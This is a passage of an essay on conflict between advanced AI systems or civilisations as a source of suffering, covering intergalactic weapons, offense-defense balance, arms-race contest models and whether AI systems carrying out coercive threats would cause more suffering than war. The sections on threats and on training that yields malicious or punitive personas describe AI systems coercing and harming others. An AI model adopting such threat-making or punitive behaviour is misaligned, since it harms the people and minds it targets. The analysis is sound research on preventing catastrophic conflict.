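The second weapon is the *relativistic kill vehicle*, a projectile that travels at close to the speed of light and destroys its target by hitting it. Unlike a beam, it can carry sensors, choose a target as it approaches and steer towards it. But the light from its launch arrives first. At 90% of the speed of light, the journey takes about 2.78 million years, so a defender who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years of warning. At 99%, the warning would be about 25,000 years. A defender who noticed the projectile only after it had entered the galaxy might still have decades or centuries.

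Defenders can use lasers to blind the projectile and push it off course instead of destroying it. It will then probably fly on through empty space. The anonymous review objects that the push would have to be hard. It estimates, for example, that moving a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres sideways in the last 4,000 seconds of its flight would take 10<sup>20</sup> joules. But accelerating that projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10<sup>26</sup> joules, a million times as much. Even if only one in 10,000 of the defender's shots hit, the defender would use only a hundredth of the energy the attacker used. The attacker's best hope would be to aim lasers at the defender's sensors and send too many projectiles at once for the defender to track.

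Invasion fleets are the third weapon, and Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) reprints Millidge's account of why they are the least promising. Lasers at home can push a ship up to speed, but the ship must carry the fuel to slow down. Suppose its engines expel exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, about the most that fusion could provide. To stop from 90% of the speed of light, it would need about 2.5 million tonnes at the start of braking for each tonne left at the end. From half the speed of light, it would need about 240 tonnes.

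Braking would also give the fleet away, since its exhaust would point at the defenders for thousands of years. The anonymous review notes that a ship could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic sail against the thin gas between galaxies. Millidge had considered this and replied that the drag would produce radiation, so a sail would save fuel but not hide the ship. Any ships that survived would face an opponent with a whole galaxy's industry nearby. Millidge therefore thinks attackers would send ships only after a long bombardment, and that these would probably be small self-replicating probes that could hide in the ruins and build weapons there.

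This assumes the defenders have prepared. They would have to move away from planets and stars, whose positions an attacker can predict, and live in billions of habitats that change course at random. They would also need spare factories, and sensors far outside the galaxy. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog". A small version of this defence already exists around Earth. According to Inkstick, constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence.

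### Does the conclusion survive?

The anonymous review lists nine objections to Millidge's argument but concludes that Millidge is probably right. Some of the objections are correct but don't change that conclusion. For example, Millidge suggests that defenders could shelter from lasers behind a black hole, but its gravity would bend the light and focus some of it on the space behind. That rules out one hiding place, but defenders could still hide elsewhere in the galaxy.

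The review also argues that lasers thousands of light years apart could not keep their light waves in step, but they would not need to, because separate beams can add their power by hitting the same place at a prearranged time. Another objection is that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones, so dispersal cannot make a civilisation invisible. But Millidge's defence against lasers relies mainly on being unpredictable, and an attacker could learn from the heat only where a habitat was 2.5 million years ago.

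The assumption that the two sides are equal matters more. A civilisation with a million times its rival's energy could withstand losing a million joules for each joule the defender used. Differences that large seem unlikely between two fully settled neighbouring galaxies, but are quite possible while one side is still growing. Millidge also assumes that civilisations millions of years more advanced than ours will not discover physics that overturns the calculation.

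The conclusion still holds for equal and well-prepared civilisations in different galaxies. The correction about the lasers strengthens it, because the correction implies that distant attacks are harder and does not affect the argument for dispersal.

### Fewer wars, but longer ones

If defence is strong, an AI that only wanted more paperclips would make fewer by invading a neighbouring galaxy than by using its own, so Wiblin expects each galaxy to stay with whoever settled it first. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* makes a similar point about individual stars, which their first owners could keep indefinitely if they are easy to defend. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, concludes from the history of nuclear deterrence that wars between civilisations would be rare because an attacker could hardly ever be sure of success.

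But Millidge also expects that a war between galaxies would last for millions and perhaps billions of years. Part of the reason is the delay in communication. Suppose the attackers open fire with lasers in year 0, and the first beams arrive 2.5 million years later. The defenders surrender at once, but their message doesn't arrive until year 5 million. The attackers stop firing as soon as they receive it, but the light already on its way keeps arriving until year 7.5 million. The defenders would therefore be bombarded for five million years after surrendering. Projectiles, unlike light, could carry instructions to turn aside if they picked up the message.

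Defence that takes few resources could also prolong the war, because neither side would become exhausted. Millidge thinks an attacker could keep up a siege indefinitely with a small but noticeable share of its energy, and a defender could resist with less. Even the expansion of the universe would not separate a side in the Milky Way from one in Andromeda. According to a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expansion will cut off our local group of galaxies from everything else in 100–150 billion years, but both galaxies belong to that group.

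If stronger defence makes wars rarer but longer, it could either reduce or increase the expected amount of war. Suppose it cut the chance of a war from 10% to 0.1% but lengthened the war from a thousand years to ten million years. The expected years of war would rise from 100 to 10,000.

A year of such a war might involve little suffering, though. If an attacker destroyed nine-tenths of a galaxy's habitats over ten million years, each resident would have about a 1 in 4 million chance per year of dying in an attack. That is hundreds of times lower than people's current risk of dying on the roads. A direct hit by a laser or a relativistic projectile would also kill almost instantly. Most of the suffering would probably come from whatever the two sides kept running in order to fight. If the war effort kept one mind in 10,000 in misery for the ten million years, the total would be as much as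 a thousand years of misery for everyone.

### Attackers who might fight anyway

Millidge recognises that some attackers would not care whether they gained more from a war than they lost. He calls them irrational, but war may be the best available means for an agent that sincerely wants its rival destroyed. Torres imagines colonies that adopt an extreme form of negative utilitarianism and try to end all suffering by killing everyone who can suffer. Such a colony could not achieve this by seizing empty stars or broadcasting its views, so Ćirković's arguments would not apply to it. Wiblin notes that its campaign would be visible across the universe and might provoke others to intervene. A colony with a narrower aim, such as stopping a practice it hated, could probably achieve more by trade.

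Attackers might also strike a civilisation before it had prepared, when nearly all its people and industry might still be around stars and far easier to destroy. But a distant attacker could not count on the civilisation still being unprepared when the attack arrived. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) points out that humans went from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes in about 10,000 years. If observers in Andromeda saw a species making its first stone tools and fired immediately, their beam would arrive five million years after the tools were made. By then the species might have spread throughout its galaxy. For attackers 100 light years away, the delay would be only 200 years, so nearby attackers are a greater threat to young civilisations than distant ones.

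The speed of that progress could itself motivate an attack. People on a vessel travelling towards Earth at extremely close to the speed of light might see all 10,000 years pass in less than a year. *Redshifted civilizations* argues that such travellers would have a strong reason to hide from others or to destroy them before they became dangerous. Korhonen thinks a rational civilisation should not attack merely because another might one day become a threat. According to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016), he reasons that a few survivors could rebuild, learn from the attacker's technology and retaliate, and that other civilisations might join them.

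Some weapons might make dispersal useless. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone (2025) worries about self-replicating machines and *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. With enough independent civilisations, even a tiny risk from each adds up to a large one. If 100,000 civilisations each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of setting off such a disaster, it would probably happen within 7,000 years. Ćirković replies that nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible. If it is, it would kill its victims before they could notice it and leave nobody to suffer afterwards. Self-replicating machines are much more relevant to byproduct suffering, because they could keep a war going after the civilisations that built them had gone.

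### Rivals on one planet

The first powerful AI systems with different goals will probably all be on Earth. They could not disperse across a galaxy, and might depend on the same power stations and chip factories. A defender would have almost no time to react to an attack, and an attacker would have up-to-date information about its targets.

| Where the rivals are | Age of the attacker's information when its laser hits | Who has the advantage |
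|---|---|---|
| Same planet | about a tenth of a second at most | unknown |
| Same solar system | minutes to hours | the attacker, according to *Colder Wars* |
| Neighbouring stars | about eight years or more | the defender, slightly, according to Millidge |
| Neighbouring galaxies | five million years | the defender, strongly, according to Millidge |

*Colder Wars*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that wars between planets or neighbouring stars would favour whoever struck first. An attacker could send comets and asteroids towards a planet from the outskirts of that planet's own solar system, and the victims could not tell who had moved them and might retaliate against the wrong party. The essay adds that shattering an incoming object would not help, because the same mass would keep coming as rubble.

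Whether breaking up an incoming object would protect Earth depends on when the defenders act. If they broke it up a year before impact and gave the pieces a sideways speed of ten metres per second, the pieces would drift about 300,000 kilometres and miss Earth by a wide margin. The essay's most extreme weapon is a moon moving at close to the speed of light, but accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to even half the speed of light would take all the Sun's energy for about 25,000 years. An asteroid at ordinary speed can still do enormous damage, and its victims might not know whom to blame. According to the essay, it is unclear whether a planet or a well-armed asteroid would win a fight between them.

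According to the Nautilus article on military theory, wars within the solar system would be slower. The long distances and the large amounts of energy needed would make it hard to destroy an enemy in one assault, so the sides would more likely bomb cargo ships, jam signals and cut off supplies until one of them gave up. The article also reports the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's view that shared fragility could prevent war. One large hole in the dome of a space colony could kill thousands, and Earth is exposed to meteors, so everyone would have something to lose. This vulnerability would deter an AI much less if it had backups elsewhere and did not care about the people in the dome.

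An early war would affect fewer minds than a war between galaxies, and would probably be much shorter. But an early war could be more likely if AIs expect defence to be strong later. If whoever settles a galaxy can hold it almost forever, the period before settlement may be the last time one AI can stop another from taking a share.

A larger prize also makes a bargain harder to reach. In A and B's dispute over a stock worth 100, the range of acceptable splits was 20 wide, the sum of their costs. Suppose instead that the stock is a whole galaxy, still counted as 100, and that a war on one planet would cost each side only a millionth of the galaxy's value. The range shrinks to 0.0002. If the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 100.0002%, no split would satisfy both. Two well-informed systems could easily disagree by that much.

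This calculation assumes that each AI values the second half of the galaxy as much as the first. An AI that mainly wanted enough energy for a limited project would prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of getting everything, so it would have good reason to settle before a war began.

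## Resources diverted into arms

A and B could settle their dispute over a stock worth 100 without losing anything in battle. But any settlement depends on what each side could win by fighting, so both have a reason to arm before they negotiate. They might use up much of the stock building weapons for centuries, even if they never fire one.

### Arming without fighting

Economists study this problem with a model called a *contest*. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict as any interaction in which the parties pay for inputs that work against each other, which covers lobbying and lawsuits as well as arms races. In the simplest version, A spends *x* on arms, B spends *y*, and each side's chance of winning a prize worth *V* equals its share of total spending. After paying for its arms, A can expect to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

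Suppose the prize is worth 100 and B has spent 1. A's best reply is to spend 9, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and an expected gain of 81. B would then do best to spend 21, and A would respond with about 24.8. The race ends when each side spends 25, because neither can then gain by spending more or less.

If A spends *x* on arms and B spends *y*, one more unit raises A's chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)². For a prize worth *V*, A keeps spending until *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1, and B keeps spending until *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if *x* = *y*, so each side spends *V*/4, and together they spend half the prize on arms. With a prize of 100, each side can expect 25, although each could have expected 50 if neither had armed. Neither can reach 50 by disarming alone, because a rival with any weapons would then take the whole prize.

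The total waste grows with the number of rivals. If *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value. Ten rivals would spend 90% of it, and a hundred would spend 99%, even though each of the hundred would spend less than 1%.

Resources can be diverted into arms even without a war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe two sides that first arm and then either fight over or divide what they have produced with their remaining resources. If they divide it according to their chances of winning, they arm exactly as much as they would have for a fight. Settling therefore prevents the destruction that fighting would have caused, but the resources used for weapons are still lost.

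Other ways of dividing the prize lead to less arming. Suppose a war would destroy half of the stock of 100, and the sides agree to share equally whatever they save by not fighting. Their relative strength then affects only how they divide the other 50, so each spends 12.5 on arms instead of 25. If two AI systems could commit to an equal split of the whole stock, however strong either became, they would have no reason to arm against each other.

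A side may have to divert just as much into arms when its rival is poorer. In the same model, if one side starts with resources of 140 and the other with 60, both put 50 into arms, because the poorer side has less to lose by cutting its own production and as much to gain by seizing a share of the total. The poorer side puts five-sixths of its resources into weapons and ends up, on average, as well off as the richer side. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the "paradox of power". It no longer holds if the poorer side has less than a third of the richer side's resources.

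### When defence is strong

Suppose instead that one side already holds the prize and that defending it is easier than attacking it, so each unit the defender spends counts θ times as much as a unit the attacker spends. If the defender spends *x* and the attacker spends *y*, the defender keeps the prize with probability θ*x*/(θ*x* + *y*). The same calculation shows that each side spends θ*V*/(1 + θ)².

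| Defender's advantage (θ) | Each side's spending on a prize of 100 | Share of the prize spent on arms | Defender's chance of keeping the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 17% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 2% | 99% |

When the defender's advantage, θ, is large, the attacker gains little from each extra weapon, and the defender needs few weapons to stay safe. The total diverted into arms is the same if each side holds half of the prize and has to arm for both attack and defence. Between galaxies, where distance favours defenders, θ might well be 100 or more. Even if only 2% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars went to arms, that would be two billion stars.

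The assumptions behind these percentages could be wrong in either direction. Nobody knows whether a side's chance of winning equals its share of spending, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate from real conflicts how weapons affect the chance of winning. If luck mattered more and weapons less, both sides would spend less. The model also leaves out limits on what each side needs, which would weaken the motive to arm, and binding agreements, which two AIs might reach by inspecting each other's factories.

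Other omissions could make the burden heavier. The model assumes that each side arms only once, but in a long standoff weapons wear out and rivals invent better ones. It also assumes that each side has resources worth a quarter of the prize to spend. Two AI systems on Earth competing for a galaxy would own only a tiny fraction of what was at stake, so the model implies that they should put everything they could spare into arms.

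Military spending can also have useful side effects, which the model ignores. Skaperdas and Vaidya mention that the internet and computers have roots in military research, but they ask why anyone should pay for weapons to get an uncertain civilian benefit instead of paying for civilian research directly.

Human states spend much less than the simple contest might suggest. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), world military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, 2.9% more in real terms than the year before. The total came to $352 per person, and the United States, China and Russia accounted for 51% of it. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row, to 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009 (SIPRI, 2026). It fell in the United States but grew by 9.2% in the rest of the world, according to *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*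 (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

The official figures are probably too low, because they leave out some spending on intelligence, veterans' care and research. But a simpler explanation for the gap between 2.5% and 50% is that the 50% is a share of whatever the sides are contesting, and most states are not contesting most of what the world produces. Nuclear weapons, alliances and law make conquest less attractive. AI systems might have none of these restraints or have better ones.

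### Costly peace and quick war

In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe give a formula for arms spending that produces the same result whether defence is a hundred times easier than attack or a hundred times harder. This is because in both cases the outcome depends mainly on who attacks whom, and extra weapons change little. They use this symmetry to challenge the usual view that the world gets steadily worse as attacking gets easier.

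In the paper's main model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms, see what the other has chosen, and decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, they face the same choices in the next period. If they fight, the loser disappears, and the winner takes its territory and never has to arm again. Each state's welfare is what it can expect to have left after paying for arms and war. As the advantage shifts from defence to offence, welfare falls and then rises again. It is highest when defence is very strong and lowest somewhere in the middle.

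On the left side of the U, where attacking is hardest, a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. As attacking gets easier, each state needs more weapons, so peace becomes more expensive. Eventually states can't afford enough weapons to deter their rivals, and war follows.

As offence grows stronger still, the war becomes less costly for two reasons. Striking first starts to matter more than having the larger force, so states spend less on arms, and wars get shorter. Bressler and colleagues assume that the chance of a military operation ending in stalemate is 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the attacker's advantage. A war would then take about 11 operations on average if defenders had a ten-to-one advantage, two if the sides were evenly balanced, and 1.1 if attackers had a ten-to-one advantage.

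They find a similar pattern in Napoleon's campaigns. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in little more than two months. Russia was much harder to conquer, so he assembled 685,000 men for the 1812 invasion, most of whom died, deserted or were captured. Their example of an expensive peace is Nazi Germany, where military spending rose from 1% of national product in 1933 to 20% in 1938. Many cities there were rationing butter and meat by 1935. The historian Adam Tooze argues that rearmament on this scale itself made peace harder to sustain.

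The right side of the U is less certain than the left. If a war would ruin even a side that was certain to win, neither side attacks, however easy attacking is. States that care about the distant future as much as the present put everything they have into a war, because the winner's reward lasts forever. In that case, easier attack shortens the war but doesn't reduce spending on arms. An AI system with plans for the next billion years might be that patient. Bressler and colleagues also warn that leaders have often expected a quick victory and got a long war of attrition, as Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980.

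A more basic limit is that this model measures only the states' welfare, so a mind that suffers in the war counts only if one of the states values it. A quick war can therefore look efficient because it leaves the winner with all the resources and no need for weapons, even if the winner then uses those resources in ways that cause widespread suffering.

### Racing for empty stars

Rivals can also waste resources without building weapons. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who spread from star to star by sending out "seeds", small ships that can each found a new colony. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever arrives first gets it. Settlers who sacrifice everything else for speed then come to dominate the frontier, ahead of those who stop to build something lasting.

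Suppose that two seeds from each colony survive to found new ones, so the number of colonies at the frontier doubles with every generation. Some settlers could then launch a little earlier, or aim for stars a little farther away, and accept heavier losses. As long as at least one seed per colony survived, their numbers would not fall, and they would pull ahead to become the new frontier. This can continue until, on average, exactly one seed from each colony survives, at which point a colony that could build a million seeds would lose 999,999 of them.

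Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which consumes the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that cannot support rapid growth would survive the first wave of settlers, and slower settlers might use them later. Hanson also expects those who fall behind to hurry after the frontier instead of building stable civilisations where they are.

This requires many generations of settlers who differ in their values and do not coordinate. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection has many generations in which to act. If ships could cross enormous distances in one journey, a civilisation might settle the universe in a few generations and with limited resources. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Settlers who wanted to create happy lives could also race first and create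 them afterwards, if the race left them enough resources.

### Lost value and added suffering

Waste on this scale does not necessarily involve suffering, though it sounds like a moral disaster. In a 1953 speech that Skaperdas and Vaidya quote, President Eisenhower called every gun and warship "a theft from those who hunger and are not fed". He meant people who already existed and would be hungrier because of the weapons. But most of the resources used in a war between advanced AI systems might otherwise have gone to minds that did not exist yet.

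Suppose weapons use up energy that would have supported a trillion happy digital minds. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, would count this as an enormous loss, perhaps worse than all the suffering in the war. Torres, in Nautilus, reports a similar argument by Bostrom, who thinks failing to settle space would be tragic because so many worthwhile lives would never exist. Torres doubts the lives would be worthwhile. Even if they were, their absence would matter little to someone concerned only with suffering, because minds that never exist feel nothing and nobody misses them.

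Many people hold views somewhere in between. They might regret the loss of a happy future but consider preventing agony more urgent. On any of these views, if diverting resources into arms only prevents happy lives, value is lost but byproduct suffering does not increase.

Diverting resources into arms adds suffering if the arms industry runs on processes that can suffer, or if it takes resources away from relieving existing suffering. German families who went without butter and meat were worse off in a way that people who never come to exist cannot be. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate that conflict of all kinds, including the destruction it causes, costs countries an average of 8% of their consumption. The estimate is close to half in many poor countries, where deprivation is most likely to cause suffering.

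Building weapons deprives those who suffer of help only if the resources would otherwise have gone to helping them. A government that cut its military budget might spend the money on hospitals, or it might cut taxes for people who were already comfortable. An AI system that was indifferent to suffering would not have used its energy for relief even in peacetime, so its weapons would not reduce the help available. But a compassionate system that had to put half its resources into defending itself might have to abandon half of the minds it would otherwise have helped.

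Diverting resources into arms can also reduce suffering, for example if an AI fires lasers at empty space with a star's energy that it would otherwise have used to run miserable workers.

### The peace baseline

Whether diverting resources into arms increases or reduces suffering depends on the *peace baseline*, the net suffering that the same resources would have caused without a war. Suppose the rivals put *D* units of resources into arms. If each unit causes *w* units of suffering in the arms industry and would have caused *p* in peacetime, diversion changes total suffering by *D*(*w* − *p*). The value of *p* is negative if peaceful use would have relieved more suffering than it caused.

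The table shows what this means when the rivals divert 50 units. The figures are invented.

| Suffering per unit in peaceful use (*p*) | Suffering per unit in the arms industry (*w*) | Change caused by diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 150 more |
| 2 | 0 | 100 less |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| −3 | 0 | 150 more |

In the last row, the weapons and their makers feel nothing, but the diversion does as much harm as in the first row because it prevents relief. In the third row, the same 50 units might have supported a paradise. A classical utilitarian would count its loss as bad, but the change in suffering is still zero.

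Nobody can measure *p* for a future civilisation. In the best-known relevant estimate, Tomasik gives a chance of about 70% that space settlement would increase total suffering. This is his personal judgement and does not come from a formal model. The estimate does not count happiness, so someone could accept it and still think that settlement would be good overall.

Tomasik's main reason is the amount of energy involved. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that captured all of the Sun's light could run vastly more computation than biology does now. If it used all that energy, suffering per unit of energy would have to fall by a factor of two billion to keep total suffering the same. Tomasik thinks more computation would probably mean more suffering unless the computation contained exceptionally little of it.

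Tomasik also compares how settlers might relieve suffering with how they might spread it. They could rescue animals on other planets from suffering, an idea that David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". But nobody has found any such animals, and any that exist may not be sentient. Some environmentalists would also want to leave them alone. Settlers could more easily take Earth's animals, which we know can suffer, to lifeless planets. Tomasik expects something similar from unforeseen discoveries. If people found a huge new source of computing power, he thinks most of them would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

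The case against Tomasik's estimate starts with the other 30%, which he takes seriously. Future people may understand suffering much better than we do, and they can act on what they learn only if they still exist. He replies that they may not do the right thing even if they know what it is.

Aliens could also change the result. Suppose that aliens would settle a region if humans did not, and that human settlement would cause half as much suffering as theirs. Then human settlement leads to less suffering if the chance of aliens arriving is above 50%. If humans also have an even chance of losing control to something as harmful as the aliens, the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come, but he says such considerations are a main reason for his uncertainty.

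In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković agrees that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of the cosmic future, but fears that people will take the sceptics too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space. His argument concerns lost value, so it does not contradict Tomasik's estimate.

Even if the 70% figure is right, it is not the probability that diverting resources into arms would reduce suffering, because Tomasik compares settling space with not settling it. Once two civilisations have captured their stars, the relevant comparison is between using a star to power weapons and using it to power ordinary projects, and both might involve a great deal of suffering. The estimate also covers futures in which humans or post-humans settle space, whereas the rivals in a war might be AI systems with quite different goals. Tomasik expects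 some of those systems to cause significantly more suffering than an AI with humane values, and others to cause less.

A probability also doesn't show how much suffering would be added or relieved. Suppose there is a 70% chance that peaceful use of the resources would add 1 unit of suffering and a 30% chance that it would relieve 10. Peaceful use would then relieve 2.3 units on average, even though it would probably make things worse. In reality, the possible increase may well be larger than the possible reduction. Settlers can relieve only suffering that would otherwise exist, which is mostly the suffering on Earth if there are no aliens nearby, and they could add far more than that.

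There are some reasons to expect *w* to be higher than *p*. A peaceful civilisation has time to improve its workers' lives, while a side that fears defeat may put this off. But if settlers were racing for empty stars as Hanson describes, they would be under the same pressure to sacrifice everything for speed even without a war, and workers in their ordinary industry might suffer no less than workers in an arms industry.

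The share of resources spent on arms limits how much diversion can change total suffering. If arms take half of all resources, total suffering doubles when the arms industry contains three times as much suffering per unit of resources as peaceful use would have. If arms take 2%, the industry would have to contain 51 times as much. An arms industry that contained no suffering would halve the total in the first case and reduce it by only 2% in the second. Diversion could therefore greatly increase or reduce suffering between evenly matched rivals who are hard to defend. Between well-defended galaxies, most of the suffering would probably be in the 98% of resources that each side kept using for its own purposes.

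## Whether executed threats would cause more suffering than fighting

Most researchers who study AI conflict as an s-risk worry more about threats than about fighting. An army causes suffering as a side effect of trying to win, but a side that makes a threat chooses a harm because its rival dreads it. If AI systems carried out even a few such threats, they might cause more suffering deliberately than as a byproduct of all their wars.

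### What s-risk organisations work on

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) states this view most clearly. It repeats a warning from the group's research agenda that strategic threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Expected suffering is the amount of suffering a risk would cause multiplied by its probability, so the warning could be correct even if AI systems hardly ever carried out such threats.

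The warning is cautious, covers only threats against a side with altruistic values, and does not compare threats with fighting. The Cold War, the agenda's main historical example of danger from strategic threats, shows that threats can be dangerous, but it is poor evidence that executed threats cause more suffering than fighting. Neither superpower carried out its nuclear threats, while the wars of the same period in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan killed millions, although some of that killing was itself meant to coerce.

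The Center on Long-Term Risk continued to emphasize deliberate harm in its later work. In an overview of its research on multi-agent systems, it counted several kinds of deliberately caused suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor writes that the Center is "primarily concerned" with deliberately created suffering during conflict between AI systems. Taylor proposes testing models for tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts and punish wrongdoers disproportionately.

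The Center on Long-Term Risk now has two main lines of research, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). One is about bargaining methods that could prevent catastrophic conflict, and the other is about how language models acquire malicious personas, which can happen when developers train a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour. A malicious system might hurt others without making any threat, so the group's concern has widened from threats to cruelty in general. The older agenda still influences its priorities, according to its *Research* page.

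These priorities are weak evidence about which source of suffering is larger. The 2020 plans justify the focus on conflict by saying that the problem is tractable and neglected as well as important, and they give no figures. Few people are involved, and they have often worked together. Much of their research would be useful whichever source were larger, because better bargaining would prevent both wars and threats. Taylor also wants to measure appetite for risk, arguing that an agent that likes gambles will be more willing to fight.

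### The argument for threats

The argument that executed threats would cause more suffering than fighting has three premises. The first is that carrying out a threat should cause far more suffering per unit of resources than anything that happens by accident, because a threat is aimed at what its target most wants to avoid. The second is that some sides will carry out their threats. The third is that they will use enough resources to do so that the total suffering is not small.

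An invented example shows why deliberate harm might be so much worse. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to use a unit of energy, of which 999 cause one unit of suffering each and one causes 10,000. A side that is indifferent to suffering picks whichever use helps it fight. That choice is effectively random with respect to suffering, so it causes about 11 units on average. A side that wants the most suffering causes 10,000, about 900 times as much. But if the suffering from the 1,000 uses were spread evenly between 0 and 10,000, a random choice would cause 5,000 on average, and deliberate harm would be only twice as bad.

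The premise therefore depends on the worst experiences being both rare and extreme. They seem to be in human life, where most kinds of work are at worst tiring or dull, and very few things hurt as much as a severe burn. We don't know whether the same is true of digital minds.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how executed threats could affect an otherwise excellent future. They hope that groups with different values will be able to trade so that each gets most of what it wants, but threats could spoil this. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he complies, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

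Suppose that executed threats use 1% of all resources and the other 99% go to the best possible use. If a unit of resources spent on the worst harm does as much bad as a unit spent on the best use does good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of its maximum. If the harm counts for 100 times as much, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1% of its maximum, which is worse than nothing.

More generally, if threats use a share *s* of resources and harm counts for *k* times as much as good, the future is worth (1 − *s*) − *ks* times its maximum value. This falls to zero when *s* = 1/(1 + *k*).

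| Weight of harm relative to good (*k*) | Value left if executed threats use 1% | Share that would cancel all the value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | −1% | 1% |

In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) says he weights bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as heavily as goods such as happiness. At those weights, if 1% of resources went to executed threats, the damage would be serious but most of the value would remain.

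The damage could be greater for two other reasons. Extreme suffering may take fewer resources to create than an equal amount of happiness, which would raise *k* even for someone who cared about both equally. Some moral views also put an upper limit on the total value of good things but no limit on the total badness of bad things. Someone with such a view might think a thousand flourishing galaxies are hardly better than one, but a thousand miserable galaxies are a thousand times as bad as one. In a large enough future, even a small share of misery would then outweigh everything good.

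None of this shows that threats are worse than fighting. The weight *k* compares suffering with happiness, so it doesn't affect a comparison between two sources of suffering. A process that is a tenth as bad per unit of resources causes just as much suffering if it runs on ten times the resources, whether or not anyone intended it. It does matter how much worse one considers agony than milder misery. Someone who thinks that no amount of discomfort could be as bad as an hour of torture has a strong reason to worry more about threats.

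Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that they have not looked closely at threats, though the subject is important. They note that there is very little public writing about it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. That is a sensible reason not to publish, but it means outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

### What a target dreads

A threatened outcome has to be bad for the target, but it need not involve suffering. If an AI system wanted only paperclips, an adversary could threaten to destroy its factories, and any suffering that the destruction caused would be a byproduct.

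Even a side that cares about others may dread something else more than suffering. A classical utilitarian might care as much about protecting a trillion happy lives as about preventing misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill considered threats to destroy or withhold good things and found them less worrying, because causing a specific harm generally gives a threatener more leverage for the same resources. This argument is convincing when the target gives extra weight to suffering, but less so when the target weighs happiness and suffering equally, because one act can destroy something permanently, while suffering lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying the power for it.

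A threat also doesn't have to be as bad as the premise implies. A side that demands a tenth of its rival's resources only has to make refusing look worse than losing a tenth. If it found a way to cause the same harm with a hundredth of the energy, it could use less energy instead of causing more suffering. The premise that threats are unusually efficient therefore weakens the premise that they would use a substantial share of resources.

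Doubt about whether a side will carry out its threats, by contrast, would force it to threaten greater harm. A target that sees only a 10% chance of a threat being carried out might ignore any threat less than ten times as bad as the concession demanded. A side that is hard to believe would rarely carry out its threats, but would cause more suffering when it did.

### When threats fail

Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, and a rival gains nothing by threatening a target that it knows will refuse to give in. Two systems that understood each other perfectly would therefore never carry out a threat, unless they enjoyed doing so.

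Real systems could fail in several ways, most of which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists in its overview. A target may wrongly think that its rival is bluffing. Greater intelligence might not prevent this, since each side has reasons to hide its plans and the same evidence can fit many beliefs about what a rival will do. A system may also punish a breach that never happened. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that the alarm was false. A machine that had bound itself to retaliate automatically would have acted on the alarm without such a check.

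Two sides can also commit too early, one to refusing all threats and the other to punishing any refusal, before either learns what the other has done. The same problem arises when two AIs both lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. A firm policy of refusing threats protects a side only if its rivals learn of the policy in time and believe it.

A system would gain nothing from a target that had already refused its threat, but if it expected to meet many more rivals, it might carry out the threat to show them that it follows through. Other systems might want to punish for its own sake. The Center suggests in its overview that evolution may have led some humans to value harming others for its own sake because punishment or a reputation for toughness was useful, and that training could affect AI systems similarly. Taylor wants to find out whether training a model to resist exploitation also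 makes it more punitive. If it does, developers who tried to build systems that refuse threats might end up with systems that are more eager to carry out threats of their own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that laws would solve the problem. They suspect that no objective rule could separate all harmful threats from ordinary bargaining, and they are not sure that every group would accept such a rule if it existed. Most countries ban blackmail and threats of violence, but Bob can legally ask Alice for money and tell her that he will be sad without it, even if this distresses her.

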